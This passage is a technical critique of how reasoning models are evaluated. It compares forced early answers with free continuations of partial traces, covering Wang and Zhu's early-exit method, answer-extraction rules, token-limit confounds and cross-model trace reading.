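The 54-point gap for Qwen3-32B doesn't match the 36-point gap between 70% and 34%. Wang and Zhu report several continuation scores for this cut, from 70% to 82%, probably because some count the problems that pass, while others average over continuations or leave out unsolved problems. The size of the early gap is therefore uncertain, but the gap shrinks by much more than these scores differ.

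The gap between forced answers and continuations also depends on the answer prefix. Across Wang and Zhu's five prefixes, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode got between 5% and 41% of forced answers right on 100 problems, and GPT-OSS got between 0% and 26%. The partial traces were the same for every prefix, so missing reasoning can't explain this variation. But even with the best prefix, GPT-OSS's forced answers were 68 percentage points less accurate than its continuations.

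### How often forcing fails

Wang and Zhu write in their summary that forcing fails on 42% of the cases that continuation recovers. The 42% is actually 208 cases out of all 500 problems. Only about 350 problems passed the continuation test, and 208 out of 350 is 59%. The published percentages imply roughly this division:

| | Forced answer right | Forced answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the continuation test | 142 | 208 | 350 |
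| Did not pass | 28 | 122 | 150 |
| Total | 170 | 330 | 500 |

On about 28 problems, the forced answer was right but the continuations were unreliable, which reduces the net difference from 42 points to 36. The 59% is the figure to use for how often forcing misses an answer that the model would otherwise reach.

### Two wrong answers

Wang and Zhu describe two failures of Qwen3-32B at the 10% cut. In both, all eight continuations were right.

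One problem asks for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The terms form 50 pairs, each worth −1, so the sum is −50. The forced answer was 50, even after 80% of the trace. Wang and Zhu classify this as a dropped sign. But 50 is also the number of pairs, so the model may have put an intermediate result in the box.

The other problem defines f(x) = 2^x and asks for the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). The steps are:

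- f(1) = 2
- f(2) = 4
- f(4) = 16
- f(16) = 65,536
- √65,536 = 256

The forced answer was 4. Wang and Zhu identify it as f(1), the result of the first step, but f(1) is 2, and 4 is the result of the second step. It is also the square root of 16, so it would be the right answer if the problem applied f three times instead of four. The model may have stopped partway through the calculation, or it may have guessed the final answer and miscounted the steps, and the output alone doesn't show which.

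The same difficulty affects the full set of 208 failures. Wang and Zhu classify 59% as very short outputs, of one or two characters, which they treat as premature or random. They classify another 30% as intermediate values and 11% as errors of sign or counting. But an output's length is weak evidence of what the model was doing, because 50 and 4 are also very short, as are many correct answers to competition problems.

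*Thought Anchors* (2025) offers better evidence that forced answers depend on unfinished calculations. The researchers forced an answer 100 times after each sentence of a trace, using nearly the same answer prefix, and measured how much each sentence changed the distribution of answers. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed it most. The researchers also point out that earlier sentences may already determine those calculations. For example, a decision to group the terms in pairs could determine the sum without changing the forced answer until the model has done the arithmetic.

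### What the bound measures

Wang and Zhu attribute the gap to a shift in distribution. They argue that the answer prefix is unusual at the point where it appears, so it pushes the model away from the answer it would otherwise give. They support this with a mathematical bound.

Let P(a) be the probability that a free continuation ends in answer a, and Q(a) the probability that the model gives a when forced. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of answers A:

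d(P, Q) = max_A |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ_a |P(a) − Q(a)|

One possible choice of A is the set that contains only the right answer, a*. The largest difference over all sets can't be smaller than the difference for this one, so

|P(a*) − Q(a*)| ≤ d(P, Q)

Here is an example with three possible answers:

| Answer | Free continuation | Forced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
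| Wrong answer X | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Wrong answer Y | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The distance is half of 0.50 + 0.10 + 0.60, or 0.60, and the gap of 0.50 is within it.

The proof is sound, but it holds for any two distributions P and Q, even if they come from unrelated models. A gap of 54 points therefore implies a distance of at least 0.54, but it doesn't show that the wording of the prefix caused the difference. A free continuation from the 10% cut includes some 2,000 further tokens of reasoning that a forced answer lacks, so the two distributions would differ even if the model had been trained with the answer prefix thousands of times.

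The bound limits how large the gap can be, but it does not predict that a more unusual prefix will produce a larger gap. If a prefix replaced one wrong answer with another, the distance would grow while the gap stayed the same. Wang and Zhu ranked their five prefixes by how unusual they expected each to be for the model, and the gaps followed exactly that order. This would happen by chance only once in 120 times, so it is some evidence that the wording matters. But they based the ranking on judgement rather than measurement, and scoring may account for some of the differences between the gaps.

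The formula also uses a probability, Q(a*), but the forced test records one greedy answer. Suppose that on each of 100 problems, free continuations are right 80% of the time, while the forced model gives the right answer a probability of 0.40 and one wrong answer 0.45. Greedy decoding picks the wrong answer every time, so the measured gap is 80 points, although the difference in probability is only 40. Sampling the forced answer many times, as in *Thought Anchors*, would avoid this.

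### An answer held and an answer reachable

A model can "know" an answer in two senses. A model holds an answer at a cut if it can give that answer without writing any further steps. An answer is reachable if the model will probably arrive at it by writing more. A correct forced answer is good evidence that the model holds the answer, apart from lucky guesses, while a correct continuation shows only that the answer was reachable. Similarly, a student who has just read an exam question may be very likely to solve it in ten minutes without knowing the answer yet.

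The continuations were long enough to redo all the missing work. On 100 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B's continuations from the 10% cut averaged 2,276 tokens, while the part of the trace Wang and Zhu had removed averaged 2,163. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-8B's continuations averaged 6,368 tokens, against 5,949 removed. The model may not have needed all of this text, but the test doesn't show that it could have succeeded without it.

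Average continuation accuracy is also a poor guide to what a partial trace contains, because it should stay the same wherever the trace is cut. Continuing a trace that the model sampled itself is just another way to sample a full trace. In the earlier toy case, continuations succeed 95% of the time after a good opening and 10% of the time after a bad one, but the average over all openings is still 78%, the same as for free generation from the question alone. The spread does change, as individual traces move towards certain success or certain failure.

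This holds exactly if the evaluator cuts after a fixed number of tokens, keeps every problem and trace, and uses the same sampling settings and limits throughout. Cutting at a percentage of the trace distorts it a little, and keeping only problems the model has solved can distort it more. Still, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode solves 82% of MATH-500 from scratch, so a success rate of 70% to 82% from the 10% cut is about what one would expect if the first tenth of the trace had contributed nothing.

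Two further experiments by Wang and Zhu fit this reading. On 50 problems, they cut the reasoning off as early as 2% of the way through, after about 60 tokens. When the model continued freely from the earliest cut, about 90% of its answers were right, and that share hardly changed for cuts up to the halfway point. Its accuracy when forced to answer rose from 32% to 91% over the same range. Wang and Zhu take the early success as a sign that the model commits to its answer even sooner than they had thought. But 60 tokens is barely enough to restate most problems, so it seems more likely that the answers were reachable from the start and the model worked them out only as it continued.

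They also replaced 30% of the tokens in each partial trace with random ones. At the 10% cut, this lowered continuation accuracy by less than three points, which they interpret as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state. But the drop would also be small if the model could solve the problem from the question alone. At the 50% cut, where the trace contains more finished work, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 9.3 points.

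### Starting from nothing

As a control, the evaluator can run the continuation test without a partial trace, sampling eight full runs from the question alone with the same scoring, pass mark and length limit. The evaluator then subtracts their score from the continuations' score, because only the difference can be attributed to the partial trace.

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao et al., 2026) compared free and forced answers, both with a complete trace and with none. The table shows the results on AIME 2025, whose answers are whole numbers up to 999 and so very hard to guess.

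| Model | Full trace, free | Full trace, forced | No trace, free | No trace, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% | 78.0% | 28.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0% | 88.7% | 46.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

With no trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 shows a gap of 46 points between free and forced answers, because it solves some of the problems when it has room to write. The gap can't be evidence of an answer hidden in a partial trace, since there is no trace. Chen and colleagues used forced answers for the rest of their study because free generation lets a model replace missing or damaged reasoning with its own. With a complete trace, free and forced answers agree, as Carlon and colleagues also found.

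Wang and Zhu ran a version of this control. On the MATH-500 problems that Qwen3-32B could solve in thinking mode, the model scored 87.6% with none of the trace, 89.0% with the first 10% and 94.0% with the first 50%. The first 10% added 1.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, it added between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model. Wang and Zhu accept that the early part of the trace contributes little to accuracy on MATH-500. They still hold that it encodes an answer the model has already computed, but the control provides no evidence for this.

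The scores are not quite comparable, because the score for starting from nothing is a majority vote over eight runs, while the others are the average share of correct continuations. A vote usually does better than a single answer, so the trace may contribute somewhat more than 1.4 points. However, over all 500 problems, Wang and Zhu report 71.8% for the majority vote, about ten points below the 82% of a single run. Voting over the same kind of runs should rarely do so badly, which suggests that the two sets of runs differed in their limits or scoring.

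A more direct test of whether the model already had the answer would let it continue from the same cut for 20, 100, 500 or 2,000 more tokens before reading its answer. If 20 tokens are enough, the model had nearly finished, and the bare answer prefix probably caused the failure. If it needs 2,000, it still had most of the work to do.

### Early exit by continuation

Wang and Zhu used the gap to design a method for shortening traces, called Black-box Adaptive Early Exit. It pauses the trace at the 10% cut and samples eight continuations. If enough of them agree, it stops the original trace and returns the majority answer. Otherwise it repeats the test at the next cut. If too few continuations agree at every cut, it keeps the answer from the full trace. The method needs no access to the model's internals or probabilities.

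On MATH-500, this removed 68–73% of the original trace for the Qwen models without changing their accuracy. A version that checks every cut raised accuracy from 82% to 86% for Qwen3-32B and from 76% to 81% for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode. With thinking off, it raised accuracy by about one point.

The savings don't include the tokens used by the continuations. Wang and Zhu estimate that the method uses 3.6 to 5.0 times as many tokens in total as a single trace on MATH-500, and they recommend it for cases where speed matters more than computation. But their measurements suggest that it may not be faster either. The average trace in the 100-problem sample was about 2,403 tokens long. Stopping at 10% leaves 240 tokens, and a continuation then takes 2,276 more. Even if all eight continuations run in parallel, the user waits for about 2,516 tokens, slightly longer than for the original trace.

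Wang and Zhu also argue that any early-exit method based on forced answers will inherit the gap. Stopping at the first forced answer did lower accuracy by 41 to 62 points, but that rule is very crude because it accepts any answer the model gives. DEER also forces answers, but it stops a trace only when the model is confident in a trial answer. In Wang and Zhu's own comparison, DEER shortens Qwen3-14B's traces on MATH-500 to 41% of their length and raises accuracy by half a point. Forced answers can evidently support early exit if the method can detect which ones are unreliable.

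The accuracy gains are harder to judge. Wang and Zhu attribute them to overthinking, in which the model finds the right answer, keeps writing and replaces it with a wrong one. They checked the 29 problems on which early exit corrected Qwen3-8B's answer and report that the full trace had first produced the right answer in every case.

Wang and Zhu's simulation may have used the correct answers to decide when to stop. They define the continuation score as the share of continuations that are correct, and note that in real use it would have to measure agreement instead. If the simulation used the share that are correct, then with a threshold of five out of eight, the majority answer was correct every time the method stopped early, so stopping early could never make the result worse. The results are consistent with this. For Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, the method stopped early on 80.6% of problems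 and was right on 81.4%, and the two figures are similarly close for the other models. This isn't proof, and Wang and Zhu list the rule as one that doesn't use the correct answers.

### A limit on the output may explain the gains

The other doubt is about the baseline, in which thinking mode scores lower than non-thinking mode on competition mathematics. This is odd, and the model's developers found the opposite. The table compares MATH-500 scores from Wang and Zhu, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which varied the limit on output length.

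| Model and source | Output limit | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Wang and Zhu | Not stated | 82% | 91% |
| Qwen3-32B, *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 32,768 tokens | 97.2% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Wang and Zhu | Not stated | 76% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, *Qwen3 Technical Report* | 32,768 tokens | 97.4% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, Nie and colleagues | 4,096 tokens | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Nie and colleagues | 2,048 tokens | 54.8% | 68.4% |

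Wang and Zhu's scores are within three points of the developers' with thinking off, but 15 and 21 points lower with thinking on. A limit on output would have this effect, because it cuts off long traces before they reach an answer and doesn't affect short ones. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) reports the same problem with Qwen3, whose scores fell on three of six benchmarks when thinking was turned on, mostly because the model reached the token limit without answering.

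Nie and colleagues express the effect in a simple formula. If F is the share of runs that finish within the limit, α_c the accuracy of finished runs and α_t the accuracy of cut-off runs, then

accuracy = F × α_c + (1 − F) × α_t

On GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's thinking runs finished, and 99.0% of those were right. The scorer could find a right answer in only 31.8% of the unfinished runs. Weighting these two rates by their shares of the runs gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%, which matches the measured accuracy. With thinking off, the model scored 93.1% under the same limit.

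The formula also shows what share of runs would have to be cut off to explain Wang and Zhu's scores. If finished runs of Qwen3-32B are right 97.2% of the time, as in the developers' tests, and cut-off runs are never right, an accuracy of 82% means that about 16% of runs were cut off. For Qwen3-8B, the share would have to be about 22%. Those shares are plausible for a limit of a few thousand tokens. Under the 4,096-token limit, Nie and colleagues' thinking runs averaged 2,567 tokens, and more than half of those on the 284 harder problems were cut off. Wang and Zhu's Qwen3-8B runs averaged 2,881 tokens. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, since Nie and colleagues' scores are low even with thinking off, where length was rarely a problem.

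Early exit could raise accuracy by giving the model more tokens, without preventing any overthinking. Wang and Zhu let a continuation run to twice the length of the text they had removed. If a full run stopped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, a continuation from its 10% cut could use 7,200 more, and many would finish where the original had not. The same cap may also explain why, on MATH-500, the continuation score of Qwen3-32B in thinking mode fell from 81% at the 50% cut to 68% at the 90% cut. An average trace has only 288 tokens left at the 90% cut, so a continuation would have to finish within 576, and a model that checks its work might run out of tokens. Wang and Zhu suggest instead that later reasoning disturbs an answer the model already had.

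Even the 29 corrected problems could be explained by a length limit. A trace may reach the right answer, begin to check it and hit the limit before closing the think block. A program that takes the last number or box in the text could then take one from the unfinished check, making it look as if the model had replaced its right answer. Reading the ends of those 29 traces would show whether the model settled on a wrong answer.

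Results on the other benchmarks are inconclusive. On HumanEval, Qwen3-32B also scored lower with thinking on (64.6%) than off (82.9%), and early exit raised its score by 13.6 points, the largest improvement from that method. On GPQA Diamond, the model scored slightly higher with thinking on (81%) than off (79%), and its traces ran to more than 6,000 tokens, so any limit on their length must have been looser there. But the model's developers report 68.4% with thinking and 54.6% without, and differences that large suggest that Wang and Zhu counted correct answers differently.

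Rerunning the full traces with a limit of 32,768 tokens would largely settle the question. If Qwen3-32B then scored about 97% on MATH-500, overthinking could account for at most three points of error, and early exit at 86% would be a loss of eleven points instead of a gain of four. Wang and Zhu could also report accuracy separately for the runs that ended on their own, which would take less compute because they already have the traces.

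## How much of a low forced score is caused by the scoring?

A poor readout can lower a forced score even when the model would give the right answer, because the evaluator looks for that answer in the wrong place or form. This explains nearly all of a 35-point drop in the clearest published case but only a point or two in others, so evaluators have to check for it in each model.

### Scoring the letters too early

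Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight model that takes images and text. They used ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with two to five options each. In one condition, the prompt ended after the options, and they took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The model got 80.76% of 4,241 questions right. In the other, they added "Let me think step by step." and took the answer the same way immediately afterwards, before the model had written any reasoning. Accuracy fell to 45.48%.

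The added sentence makes the start of an explanation more likely as the next token, but the score still depends on a letter. Missing reasoning can't explain the drop, because the model wrote no reasoning in either condition. Li and colleagues shuffled the options in five different ways, and the top-scoring letter was the first one 93.54% of the time with the added sentence and 51.71% without it. With the sentence, the model averaged 45.78%, while always picking the first option would have scored 40%.

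The wording of the ending also affects accuracy. "Let's think step by step." lowered it by 31.6 points and "Reasoning:" by only 3.6, while endings that ask for the answer, such as "Answer:", worked well.

Li and colleagues then let the model write out its reasoning and extracted its choice afterwards, which raised accuracy to 75.24%. They counted 215 replies with no readable choice as errors. Excluding those replies gives 79.3%, close to the result from direct scoring. They also trained a probe on the model's internal activity at the position where they had read the letters too early, and it picked the right option on 78.94% of the questions.

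The probe shows that a simple classifier can find the answer in the model's activity, but not that the model would use that information. The probe was trained on labelled ScienceQA questions and may work out part of the answer itself. In the direct condition, it scored 84.27%, compared with the model's 80.76%. A correct answer in free generation does not show that the model could answer without reasoning either, because the model may work out the answer only as it writes. The direct score is therefore the best evidence that the model could answer without reasoning.

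Rescaling the letters' probabilities doesn't solve the problem. On the questions with images, the valid options had a total probability of about 2 in 100 million with direct scoring and a fourteenth of that after the added sentence. Although both totals were tiny, the top-ranked letter was right 83% of the time in one condition and 45% in the other.

The size of the effect varies widely:

| Benchmark | Model | Direct scoring | After "Let me think step by step." |
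|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.8% | 45.5% |
| AI2D (science diagrams) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.5% | 28.5% |
| AI2D | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 79.0% | 46.7% |
| ScienceQA, questions with images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.1% | 63.1% |
| MMBench (general image understanding) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.3% | 99.1% |

On MMBench, the added sentence raised the score by 5.8 points, a reversal that Li and colleagues don't explain. A preference for the first option would raise the score if the right answer usually came first in their version of the benchmark, but they report no first-option rate for MMBench.

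The same mismatch could arise when an evaluator cuts a trace and reads the option letters without adding an answer prefix.

### When the first token isn't the answer

Models often begin a reply with words such as "Sure" or "The correct answer is" instead of the answer letter, even when they aren't asked to reason. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its full reply. On MMLU, with models told to give only a single letter, the two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. Llama 2 7B scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by full reply. But full replies don't always give the higher score. Llama 2 7B refused every question on moral scenarios, so it failed that subject completely when scored by full reply.

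*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token can mislead. It may not be an option, or it may look like one but mean something else, as with the "A" in "A possible answer could be C". The paper's remedy is to begin the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". Across 14 benchmarks, this raised average accuracy for all eight chat models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, by between 1.8 points (Ministral-8B) and 25.9 points (Gemma-2-9B).

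The table shows results on MMLU. The accuracy columns compare only the option letters with one another and ignore every other token.

| Model | Top token is an option, no phrase | Top token is an option, with phrase | Accuracy, no phrase | Accuracy, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9% | 97.0% | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 99.2% | 33.9% | 72.1% |
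| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6% | 61.9% | 65.1% | 66.0% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7% | 41.2% | 76.4% | 79.7% |

Gemma-2-9B always began with "The", and adding the phrase more than doubled its accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B also rarely began with a letter, but its ranking of the letters was nearly as good without the phrase. A low share of valid first tokens is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't show how many points the readout has taken off the score.

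Prompting a model to give only the option was less reliable than prefilling. It raised Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo's to 58.1%. Prefilling can also lower scores. Gemma-7B's fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, although the average over ten phrasings was 70.4%.

With the phrase, first-token scores were usually about as high as scores from full written replies. The main exceptions were MathQA and ARC Challenge, which Cappelletti and colleagues think require more reasoning than a single token allows. A better readout can remove the scoring error, but not wrong answers caused by too little reasoning.

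### Finding the answer in a long reply

In free generation, a program has to find the answer in the text, and it can miss an answer that a person would see at once. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested several extraction rules on five open-weight reasoning models and counted a reply as wrong if the rule found nothing. The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores, with the paper's own method, Answer Regeneration, in the last row.

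| How the program finds the answer | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| An exact phrase such as "The answer is" | 3.3% | 15.3% |
| A looser search near the end of the text | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| A format that the prompt asked for | 93.5% | 52.6% |
| Many phrasings of "the answer is" | 89.6% | 68.4% |
| Answer Regeneration | 95.0% | 77.0% |

A score of 3.3% on grade-school mathematics clearly reflects the scoring rule, not the model. The choice of rule also changed the models' ranking on MMLU. Qwen3-8B ranked ahead of the 14B and 32B models under the rule that required the exact phrase, but the 14B model ranked first under the rule that accepted many phrasings.

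Answer Regeneration adds a step after the model has finished. The evaluator gives the model the question and its whole output again, adds "Answer:", and turns thinking off. The model then writes a short answer, or the evaluator reads the most likely option letter. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 87.1% with this method, compared with 82.1% with the best extraction rule. The other four models gained between 1.2 and 4.0 points, and the three Qwen3 models now ranked in order of size.

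The scoring method also changes the measured gain from reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 78.4% on MMLU without reasoning, and reasoning added 3.7 points with the best extraction rule and 8.7 with Answer Regeneration. For Qwen3-14B, the gains were 8.1 and 9.3 points, respectively. Extraction caused most of the difference between the models under the rule, where the larger model's gain was less than half the smaller one's.

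Regeneration still makes mistakes, and its answer can differ from one the model stated explicitly. People checked GSM8K replies on which regeneration and the extraction rule disagreed. Regeneration was correct in 16.3% of them and the extraction rule in 6.1%, so neither was correct in most of them.

### An answer prefix after complete reasoning

Answer Regeneration uses an answer prefix, but it doesn't suppress deliberation, because the model has already written as much as it chose to. In the earlier notation, with r now standing for the whole output and s for the prefix, the method measures

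P_regen(a | q) = Σ_r P(r | q) × P(a | q, r, s)

The outputs r have the same probabilities as in free generation, and the prefix affects only how the model states its answer at the end.

If the prefix only extracts an answer, a much weaker model should be able to do the same job. Jo and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-32B's outputs to Gemma-3-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3-32B read its own outputs. A model that small could hardly have worked out so many answers itself, so it must have taken most of them from the text.

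A stronger reader may add knowledge of its own. R1-Llama-8B's outputs scored 68.8% when it read them and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model to generate the outputs and read them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with xFinder, a pair of models trained to extract answers. They wrote replies that settled on no option, which xFinder should have marked as having no valid answer. With one style of reply, the larger xFinder model still chose an option on 58.9% of MMLU-Redux questions, and 68.2% of those choices were correct, so it was apparently answering the questions itself.

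The prefix does force an answer if the trace is unfinished. With Jo and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens, 2.8% to 6.8% of each model's outputs ended before the think block closed. Jo and colleagues consider it an advantage that regeneration also gets answers from these outputs, but the score then mixes free generation with forced answers from partial traces. The effect is small for Qwen3-32B. Only 2.8% of its outputs were unfinished, and the best rule already found a right answer in 37.1% of those, so unfinished outputs can explain at most 1.8 of the five points gained.

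### Wrong, unreadable and cut-off answers

An output may earn no credit because its answer is wrong, because the scoring program finds no usable answer, or because a limit cut it off. Evaluators should count these cases separately for both forced and free generation because they need different remedies. A person can often read an answer that the program missed, and a higher limit may let a cut-off reply finish, but neither helps with a wrong answer.

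Here is an invented example with two models and 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Unreadable | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, forced | 48 | 22 | 30 | 0 |
| Model A, free | 68 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| Model B, forced | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B, free | 61 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

Which model appears to benefit more from reasoning depends on how the evaluator scores unreadable and cut-off outputs. If the evaluator counts them as wrong, reasoning adds 20 points for model A and one point for model B. If the evaluator leaves them out, model A scores 48 out of 70 when forced (68.6%) and 68 out of 98 when free (69.4%), a gain of 0.8 points. Model B scores 60% when forced and 61 out of 70 when free (87.1%), a gain of 27 points.

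Neither convention is reliable. Cut-off outputs probably come from harder questions, so leaving them out overstates the model's accuracy. The separate counts still put limits on the gain from reasoning. Model B's free accuracy would be 61% if all 30 missing answers were wrong and 91% if they were all right, so its gain is between 1 and 31 points. Model A's gain is between −10 and +22 points, so the evaluator can't yet tell whether reasoning helped.

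Ariel and colleagues measured DeepSeek V4.1-Flash's gain over forced answers on BIG-Bench Hard under two scoring rules. The gain was 69.1 points when only answers in the exact format counted as correct, and 26.4 points when right answers in other forms also counted.

Published studies differ in how they score replies that are unreadable or cut off. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) leaves unreadable replies out of its accuracy figures. On MMLU, the smallest of its four Gemma 4 models scored 53.2% and the largest 82.1%. Counting unreadable replies as wrong would lower these scores to 46.6% and 77.7%, a larger drop for the smaller model because it had more of them. *QuickScope* (2026) searches for hard questions and counts unreadable replies as correct, so that formatting errors don't make a question look hard. *Seeking in Space* (2026) counts cut-off replies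 as unanswered and leaves a result out of the ranking if cut-offs and similar failures affect more than 15% of the replies.

A reply can also be cut off and still be readable. Garg and Sagtani's limit of 256 tokens cut off 65% of MMLU replies, but their program failed to find a letter in only 5.4% to 12.4%, depending on the model. The program therefore accepted a letter from many cut-off replies, though the model might have changed its answer if it had continued. Recording separately whether each reply was cut off and whether it was readable makes these cases visible.

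A higher limit doesn't always help, because some models stop before they finish reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning, Olmo-3-7B left its reasoning unfinished on 78.9% of GSM8K questions without once reaching the limit. Turning reasoning off is another common remedy, but the evaluator is then measuring a different mode of the model. In *Same question, different history* (2026), GLM-5.1 gave a complete answer within a fixed limit in about 23% of cases with reasoning on and about 95% with it off.

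Forced answers are especially easy to cut off because their token limits are tight. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models 16 tokens to choose an option in a decision scenario. Only 5% to 6% of replies were usable for the reasoning models they highlight. Comparing the scores of the options instead helped some models but not others. The worst affected models gave usable results in 1% to 31% of cases.

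Scoring that compares only the option letters always picks one of them, so every failure of early scoring in Li and colleagues' experiment looked like a wrong answer. Free generation, by contrast, produced 215 unreadable replies.

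## Why does the comparison come out differently on different benchmarks?

On some benchmarks a model does nearly as well when forced to answer early as when it can continue reasoning, and on others it hardly gets anything right until the trace is almost complete. The score after a cut depends on what the trace contains by then and on what the model could do without it. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated these two influences by having one model write the trace and another answer from it.

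### One model's trace, another model's answer

Cheng and colleagues had three models, the providers, write the traces and four weaker models, the receivers, read them. The table shows how well each model did with its own full reasoning.

| Model | Role | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Provider | 84% | 81% | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B | Provider | 70% | 76% | 90% |
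| GPT-OSS-20B | Provider | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Receiver | 46% | 63% | 62% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Receiver | 40% | 63% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Receiver | 37% | 62% | 25% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Receiver | 16% | 41% | 8% |

The AIME problems came from the 2024 to 2026 competitions. In each ZebraLogic puzzle, the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives in which house and owns what. The answer is a grid, which counts as wrong if any cell is wrong.

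The researchers split every trace at sentence ends into ten parts of similar length. They gave a receiver the question alone, then with the first part of the trace, then with the first two, and so on. To force an answer, they appended a prefix such as "Based on the reasoning so far, the final answer is". For free continuation, they let the receiver finish thinking before appending the same prefix. They ran each condition five times and took the majority answer.

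With complete traces, the receivers nearly matched the providers. The average difference was 0.2 points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic, so the weaker models could evidently use the text.

Cheng and colleagues then looked for answer leakage, the point at which the trace first states the correct answer. On AIME, they used a program to search for the number. On the other two benchmarks, they used another language model to read the trace, and its results agreed with a manual check on all 50 examples from each benchmark.

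### What the receivers needed to see

In 94.5% of the AIME runs where the provider was right and the receiver was right at least once, the receiver's first correct forced answer came at or after the point where the trace stated the answer. The four receivers also scored almost the same at every cut, although they differ widely in how many problems they can solve alone. Both results suggest that the receivers were mostly copying the answer from the trace.

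When the receivers could continue, 88.1% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. One of the problems asks for the number of non-negative whole-number solutions to two equations, the simpler of which is a + b + c = 300. GPT-OSS-20B's partial trace had reduced the other to

100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000

A few steps remain. Together the equations imply that (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0, so at least one of the numbers is 100, and counting the cases gives 601. R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved the problem by continuing from here. If it were forced to answer at this point, it would have to do all of this without writing anything.

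The search for the number may have placed some leaks too early, because a number such as 25 can appear in a calculation unrelated to the answer. Such mistakes would inflate the 94.5% but lower the 88.1%, so the free-continuation result is the safer of the two.

A receiver that continues may also solve the problem without any help from the trace. To deal with this, Cheng and colleagues examined 494 partial traces that did not state the answer, from cases where the receiver had failed with no trace and then succeeded with a partial one. About half mainly supplied an approach, and about half supplied concrete intermediate results. Some successes may still be luck, because the receiver got a fresh attempt at each point where the trace was cut.

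On MMLU-Pro, by contrast, 64.4% of first correct forced answers came before the trace stated the answer. The receivers' scores already differed when they saw no trace, and their ranking changed little until late in the trace. This suggests that the receivers' own knowledge helped produce the early correct answers. But the 64.4% also includes lucky guesses, because Cheng and colleagues, like Parekh and Goyal, count from the first correct answer even if later ones are wrong. Such guesses are very rare on AIME.

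On ZebraLogic, all four receivers started with low forced scores, so they could not simply recall or guess the grid. Yet 40.1% of their first correct forced answers came before the trace had stated the complete solution, because a trace can reveal the grid one cell at a time. When a forced answer was first correct, the trace had already given 82.8% of the cells on average, and the receiver could fill in the few that remained, for example by giving the last house the only colour left. With free continuation, the trace had given 37.7% of the cells on average when the answer was first correct.

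These differences affect any estimate of how much of a trace is needed. Cheng and colleagues simulated a rule that stops the provider once all four receivers give the same forced answer at two cuts in a row. The rule used 82% of the trace on AIME, 67% on MMLU-Pro and 94% on ZebraLogic, and accuracy stayed within three points of the provider's.

### Does this hold for a model reading its own trace?

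The result on copying probably carries over best, because any reader can copy a stated answer. The result on how early a model can answer, before the trace states the answer, may carry over less well. The receivers were weaker than the providers, so they may have needed to see the answer in cases where the provider could already have done the last steps without writing them. Cheng and colleagues did not test this by forcing the providers to answer from their own traces.

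The results for free continuation carry over less well. A weak model that continues a stronger model's trace gets a better start than it would have written itself, so its accuracy can rise with each additional part of the trace. A model that continues its own traces gets no such help, so its average accuracy should stay about the same wherever the evaluator cuts the trace.

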